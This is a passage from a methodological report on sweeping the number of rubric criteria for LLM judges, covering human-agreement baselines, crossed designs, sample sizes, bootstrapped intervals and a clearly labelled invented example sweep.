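None of the three sweeps against human labels shows a peak in agreement. They don't rule one out, since agreement in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* was still rising at the largest value tested, and Furuhashi and colleagues' longest lists averaged about seven items. The judges were also small or old by current standards, and a stronger model might handle a long list better.

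There is better evidence that a rubric can be too short. Image quality rose by 4.6 points when the number of criteria increased from four to eight. The judge was about ten points less accurate with only two criteria from each of Zhang and colleagues' expert-written rubrics. In both cases the shorter list probably left out things that mattered, so the results don't show that a short list with full coverage would do badly.

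The closest thing to evidence for a decline at large K is the small loss of accuracy when Recursive Rubric Decomposition searched longer for criteria and added an unreported number of them. The earlier calculations show that either uneven repetition or weak criteria could cause such a decline. But only one sweep measured redundancy, and it didn't measure human agreement.

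## Designing and reporting a sweep

A researcher who wants to explain why agreement changes with K needs to plan the sweep before running the judge, because several ordinary choices can create a false peak in agreement.

### Agreement with people as the outcome

The outcome measured in a sweep should be the judge's agreement with people on the kind of answers it will grade. Agreement among judges needs no human labels, but it is an unreliable substitute because it can rise while agreement with people stays the same.

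This happened when Han and Kim rewrote contested criteria. They ran five judges (three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) on a fifth of the items to find the contested criteria. The judges then graded the rest under six versions of each rubric, which took 129,770 requests. The table shows the change from the original rubric to the version with the contested criteria rewritten, with 95% intervals.

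| Dataset | Agreement among judges (Krippendorff's alpha) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021), Kendall |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003), macro F1 |
| Chat replies | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023), Spearman |

On the summaries, alpha was also 0.074 higher than in the control, where the editor rewrote an equal number of other criteria. On medical conversations, the interval for the fall in human agreement excludes zero, but this was one of nine planned tests and the fall isn't significant after correction (p = 0.155). Han and Kim ran no equivalence tests, and the interval for the summaries includes a fall of 0.037, so the rewriting may have lowered human agreement there too. Anyone choosing a rubric by agreement among judges would have picked this version,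 although the control agreed slightly better with the experts (0.516 against 0.494).

The researcher also has to decide whether to measure agreement within prompts or across them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels over all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the first figure came from differences between prompts, which don't help a judge pick the best of four answers to the same prompt. If the judge will be used to make that kind of choice, the sweep should use pairs of answers to the same prompt.

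A simple rule based on length or formatting is worth running on the same pairs as a baseline. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen et al.) found that surface form alone could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Accuracy of 70% on such labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge assesses anything beyond surface form, whatever its K.

### How well people agree with each other

A judge that agrees with people on 70% of pairs does almost as well as people do with each other if they agree on 72%, but much worse if they agree on 95%. For health answers, human agreement is closer to 72%. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether answers met a criterion, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. In HealthBench's own tests, agreement was 55% to 75% both among physicians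 and between models and physicians, so a better rubric has little room to show an improvement on some criteria.

Some of that disagreement may be avoidable. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguous, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the missing details to questions before collecting labels could help, though missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variance.

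A judge can agree with human raters more often than the raters agree with each other, so human–human agreement is not the ceiling it is often called. If each rater independently picks the answer most people prefer 85% of the time, two raters agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of pairs. A judge that always picked the answer most people prefer would match a single rater on 85% of pairs and the majority vote of three raters on about 94%. The human and judge figures are therefore comparable only if both use the same reference.

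*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice of human reference changes a judge's measured agreement. On one quality with a checkable answer, judges correlated at 0.418 with individual raters, and raters correlated at 0.474 with each other. The judges' correlation rose to 0.519 against the mean of three raters, but that figure isn't comparable with 0.474, which was measured between individual raters. A fair comparison holds out one rater and scores both that rater and the judge against the mean of the other two. Mukherjee and colleagues also recommend reporting judge–judge, judge–human and human–human agreement side by side. On the acceptability of the language, these were 0.356, 0.207 and 0.357 respectively, so the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but much less with people.

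Ties need the same treatment in the human and judge figures. *MindTailor* (2026) cites human–human agreement of about 0.63 with ties counted as a possible verdict and 0.81 with ties left out. The human figure also needs an interval. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) resampled conversations in the same way for people and for the judge. The two intervals overlapped on seven of eight qualities. The exception was audio clarity, where the raters' interval ran from 0.34 to 0.58 and the judge's from 0.00 to 0.30.

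### Crossing coverage with repetition

Raising K from 3 to 9 can add six new sub-concepts, six paraphrases of "the answer is correct", or some mixture. If agreement changes, the change can't be attributed to K alone. A crossed design separately varies the number of sub-concepts and the number of criteria per sub-concept.

The sweep starts from a list of, say, five sub-concepts that matter to raters. Several writers, either people or separate runs of a model, independently write one broad criterion for each sub-concept and three narrower ones that together cover the same sub-concept. This gives six kinds of rubric with the following values of K.

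| Sub-concepts covered | One criterion each | Three criteria each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |

Comparing rows shows the effect of coverage, and comparing columns shows the effect of dividing the same content more finely. Two cells have three criteria each, so the number of criteria, K, can't explain any difference between their results.

The researcher must decide in advance how to choose the sub-concepts for the smaller rubrics. Averaging over every possible choice of one or three sub-concepts shows the effect of coverage in general. If the researcher always picks the most important ones instead, the results show what a sensible author would achieve with a short rubric, and short rubrics will usually look better.

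The design needs two more conditions. The first is a no-rubric baseline, where the judge gives only an overall verdict. This baseline also needs a version with repeated calls, since repeated voting alone produced most of the gain from Branch-Solve-Merge. The second is a padded control, which adds two paraphrases of each criterion to the rubric with three broad criteria. It then has nine criteria, like the rubric with three narrow criteria for each of three sub-concepts, but no new content. If the two rubrics do equally well, the narrower criteria gave no detectable benefit beyond that of repeating the broad ones. A second padded rubric could repeat only the correctness criterion, so that it appears seven times, to test the prediction that uneven repetition lowers agreement.

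*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two checks on an experiment. A null test compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and a positive control compares conditions known to differ. In a sweep, the researcher could grade the answers twice with the same rubric as the null test, then once more with a rubric that has no criterion on correctness as the positive control. If the null test finds a difference or the positive control finds none, the other results aren't worth interpreting yet.

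### What stays fixed

At every K, a sweep should use the same judge model and version, prompt around the criteria, reference answers (if any), number of criteria per call, verdict scale, aggregation rule and treatment of ties.

Separate calls for each criterion are best for isolating the effect of K, because in a joint call each added criterion can change the verdicts on the others. They also save work, since the researcher can reuse a verdict in every rubric that contains the criterion. In the design above, eight writers each produce 5 broad criteria, 15 narrow ones and 10 paraphrases, for a total of 240. Grading both answers in 4,000 pairs on every criterion takes 1.92 million verdicts, which would cost about 3,500 dollars at the average price per request in Han and Kim's study. But if the finished judge will receive the whole rubric in one call, the sweep has to use joint calls too.

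Short yes-or-no rubrics also produce more ties, which limits their accuracy whatever they cover. If 80% of answers meet a single criterion, independently within each pair, the two answers tie in 68% of pairs. If ties count half and the judge ranks every other pair correctly, accuracy is still only 66%. Scoring each criterion from 0 to 5 reduces this problem, and reporting the share of ties at each K shows how much of it remains.

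Results for one judge may not hold for another. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, crossed ten models with three levels of prompt detail and four scales, and compared all 120 combinations with human ratings of sentences. The choice of model caused more variation than anything else. More detailed prompts made almost no difference to ratings of sentiment, but raised agreement on toxicity from 0.910 to 0.941. A sweep should therefore include at least two judges and two tasks, and report each combination of judge and task separately, because pooling them could hide opposite effects.

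### How many pairs a sweep needs

The standard error of a judge's accuracy *p* on *n* independent pairs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. At 70% accuracy on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 73%.

Two rubrics tested on the same pairs allow a more precise comparison, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. What matters is the share *d* of pairs on which exactly one rubric gives the right answer. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the general formula for the number of pairs needed to detect a difference δ. For right-or-wrong verdicts, 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, it becomes

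N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − δ²) / δ².

If one rubric is right and the other wrong on 15% of pairs, detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy requires about 2,900 pairs when both rubrics judge the same pairs. Testing them on separate pairs would require about 8,100 pairs per rubric. The table shows how the required number of pairs changes.

| Share of pairs where only one rubric is right | 1-point difference | 2-point difference | 3-point difference |
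|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 430 |
| 15% | 11,800 | 2,900 | 1,300 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,900 | 2,600 |

The smallest difference a sweep can detect therefore depends on which rubrics are being compared. Neighbouring rubrics share most of their criteria and will seldom disagree, so a small difference between them is easier to detect than one between a short rubric and a very different, longer one. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) found the same effect in methods for answering questions about videos. A gain of 3.0 points from one change was more informative than a gain of 3.5 from another on the same number of questions, because the first changed far fewer answers. A pilot of a few hundred pairs gives a rough estimate of *d*.

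Kotawala found that three of five common tools and formulas give half the correct number if the user multiplies their result for separate samples by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts.

More comparisons require more pairs. Five settings allow ten comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction for all ten raises the number of pairs needed from 2,900 to about 5,000. Correcting for only two comparisons, chosen in advance, raises it to about 3,600. Such corrections often change the conclusion. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these tests, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models weren't significant after correction.

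The pairs must also be independent. Ten pairs of answers to one question provide less evidence than ten pairs from different questions, because a rubric that misses the point of the question may fail on all ten. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error.

### Resampling questions and rubrics

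More pairs don't reduce the error that comes from testing only one rubric. Suppose the difference between K = 5 and K = 15 varies from one rubric writer to another with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one writer, the result has a standard error of at least 2 points, even with a million pairs. With eight writers, that part of the error falls to 0.7 points.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses simulations based on Chatbot Arena to show the effect of ignoring this kind of error. Intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time. The extra data narrowed the intervals but left them centred on the result of one arbitrary setup. The study's prompts all shared the same rubric, so independently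 written rubrics would probably vary more.

A paired bootstrap can include both sources of error:

1. Draw questions from the test set at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Keep all the pairs, human labels and verdicts for a question together.
2. Draw writers in the same way, and keep each writer's rubrics for the different settings together.
3. Calculate human agreement for both settings on these questions, averaged over these writers, and record the difference.
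4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) uses the same approach to resample texts and summarization systems at once, and notes that resampling only the texts treats the systems as fixed. When there are few human raters, step 1 can also resample the raters, much as *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) resamples participants and images independently.

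Step 2 works poorly with very few writers. On average, the bootstrap underestimates the variance between writers by a fifth with five writers and by an eighth with eight, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow. If different people wrote the rubrics for each setting, step 2 should draw writers separately within each setting.

### Choosing K on one set and testing it on another

The setting with the highest score usually owes part of that score to luck. If five settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will be too high by about 1.16 standard errors on average, or about 1.7 percentage points at 70% accuracy on 1,000 pairs. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give 1.03 standard errors for four options and 1.77 for 16.

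In a sweep the errors aren't independent, because every setting is graded on the same pairs. An unusually hard set of pairs lowers all five scores without affecting which setting scores highest. If any two settings differ in correctness on 15% of the pairs, the expected inflation in the top score is about 1.0 point. That is still more than twice the decline from 10 criteria to 12 in the image-generation sweep.

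The inflation can be much larger if the researcher keeps rewriting criteria after seeing the scores. In Hu and Tang's experiments, models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best on the same small set of questions. The final scores on that set were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

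The remedy is to choose K on one set of questions and estimate the judge's agreement with humans on another. The second set must also be large. When Hu and Tang measured improvements on 64 unused items, the average bias disappeared, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Reporting every setting that could plausibly be the best also helps. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) does this for leaderboards by resampling the tasks and grouping models whose possible ranks overlap. On a set of 500 programming tasks, 13 of 173 models shared the top group. A researcher running a sweep might similarly report that K = 5, 9 and 15 can't be distinguished, which is more useful than naming a winner that would change with another sample.

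### An invented sweep

The numbers in this example are invented. Eight writers produce rubrics for health answers, using the crossed design. The researcher chooses K on 1,000 pairs and tests it on 3,000 others, each from a different question. For the smaller rubrics, the researcher averages results over every possible choice of sub-concepts. Accuracy is the average agreement with a single doctor, with ties counting half, and two doctors agree on 76% of pairs. Before starting, the researcher decides to use the smallest K whose accuracy is within 2 points of the best.

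| Rubric | K | Accuracy, choosing set | Accuracy, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall question, no rubric | 1 | 67.1% | 66.8% |
| 1 sub-concept, one criterion | 1 | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| 1 sub-concept, three criteria | 3 | 62.0% | 61.9% |
| 3 sub-concepts, one criterion each | 3 | 68.8% | 68.5% |
| 3 sub-concepts, padded with paraphrases | 9 | 68.5% | 68.6% |
| 3 sub-concepts, three criteria each | 9 | 69.6% | 69.2% |
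| 5 sub-concepts, one criterion each | 5 | 71.3% | 71.0% |
| 5 sub-concepts, three criteria each | 15 | 72.2% | 71.4% |

A sweep that varies only the number of criteria, K, can show a false peak in accuracy. For example, testing rubrics with 1, 3, 5 and 9 criteria could give accuracies of 61.2%, 68.5%, 71.0% and 69.2%, which would suggest a peak at five criteria. But the nine-criterion rubric covers only three of the five sub-concepts, and when all five are covered, accuracy doesn't fall even at 15 criteria.

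On the choosing set, the 15-criterion rubric scores highest. The five-criterion rubric is 0.9 points behind and the best three-criterion rubric is 3.4 points behind, so the rule selects K = 5. The winner's accuracy drops from 72.2% to 71.4% on the test set, as expected after picking the highest score. The researcher then runs four planned comparisons on the test set, with intervals bootstrapped over questions and writers.

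| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Five sub-concepts instead of three, one criterion each | +2.5 | 1.1 to 3.9 |
| Fifteen criteria instead of five, same five sub-concepts | +0.4 | −0.8 to 1.6 |
| Narrow criteria instead of paraphrases, both with K = 9 | +0.6 | −0.6 to 1.8 |
| Five criteria instead of no rubric | +4.2 | 2.4 to 6.0 |

Covering five sub-concepts instead of three clearly helps, and so does using the five-criterion rubric instead of an overall question. Both results remain significant after correcting for four comparisons. Splitting each sub-concept into finer criteria has no clear effect, and the interval excludes a gain of 2 points or more from the ten extra criteria. K = 5 is therefore enough for this judge and these questions.

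The sweep can't show whether a sixth sub-concept would help, because no rubric contained one. Messing similarly warns that a toxicity test that omits coded hate speech can produce very precise but incomplete results.

### Telling a peak from a plateau

To show a peak at K = 5, five criteria must beat both a smaller number and a larger number on the test data, and the intervals for both differences must exclude zero. If coverage also differs between the settings, as it did between the rubrics with five and nine criteria, the decline may be due to coverage rather than length.

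A plateau also needs positive evidence, since a real difference can be non-significant when the sweep is too small. The researcher should set a margin in advance and check that the whole interval for the difference lies inside it. In the invented sweep, the change from 5 to 15 criteria has an interval of −0.8 to 1.6, which lies within a margin of ±2, so agreement has levelled off. An interval of −3.5 to 0.5 would fit either a plateau or a real decline, and the researcher would need more pairs or more writers to tell which.

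Fitting a curve to the results can produce a false peak. With evenly redundant criteria, agreement never falls as K grows. But when the criteria correlate at 0.3, a parabola fitted to the earlier formula's values at K = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 peaks at about K = 15. Every parabola has a turning point, so this peak isn't evidence of an optimal K.

Choosing the smallest K within the margin makes sense when the extra criteria exist only to improve agreement and each one takes money or effort to maintain. The margin should reflect how much harm a wrong verdict would do. A margin of 2 points accepts up to two more wrong choices in every 100 pairs, which may be fine for comparing drafts of a chatbot but too many for screening medical advice. With a margin of 1 point, the invented sweep would not have justified K = 5, because the interval includes a loss of 1.6 points.

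The rule for removing criteria should not apply to a criterion that guards against a rare but serious error, such as a dangerous dose, because no sweep of practical size would detect the effect of removing it.

### Reporting checklist

- **What K counts.** Give the number of criteria the judge applies to one answer, the number of sub-concepts they cover, and how many calls the judge makes.
- **All the rubrics.** Publish the full text for every K, including paraphrases, and state who or what wrote them and which answers or labels the writers saw.
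- **Coverage and overlap at each K.** Include the agreement between the people who labelled them. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* gives no measure of overlap.
- **Every setting tried.** Count pilots, abandoned versions and rewritten criteria, because each was another chance to get a lucky result.
- **Human agreement.** Give the judge's and the raters' figures on the same measure and against the same kind of reference, with the share of ties and the numbers of pairs, questions and raters.
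- **Intervals for differences.** Separate intervals for each K are a poor guide to the difference between two of them. Huynh and colleagues bootstrap the differences directly. State whether the bootstrap resampled questions, rubrics or both.
- **Cost.** Give the calls and the price per answer at each K.
- **Results by judge and task.** Report each combination before any average.
- **How the researcher chose K.** State the rule, the margin, when the researcher fixed them, and which data served for choosing and for testing. Han and Kim list each change to their plan with its date and reason, such as raising one judge's output limit after 9 of 90 pilot answers came back cut off.
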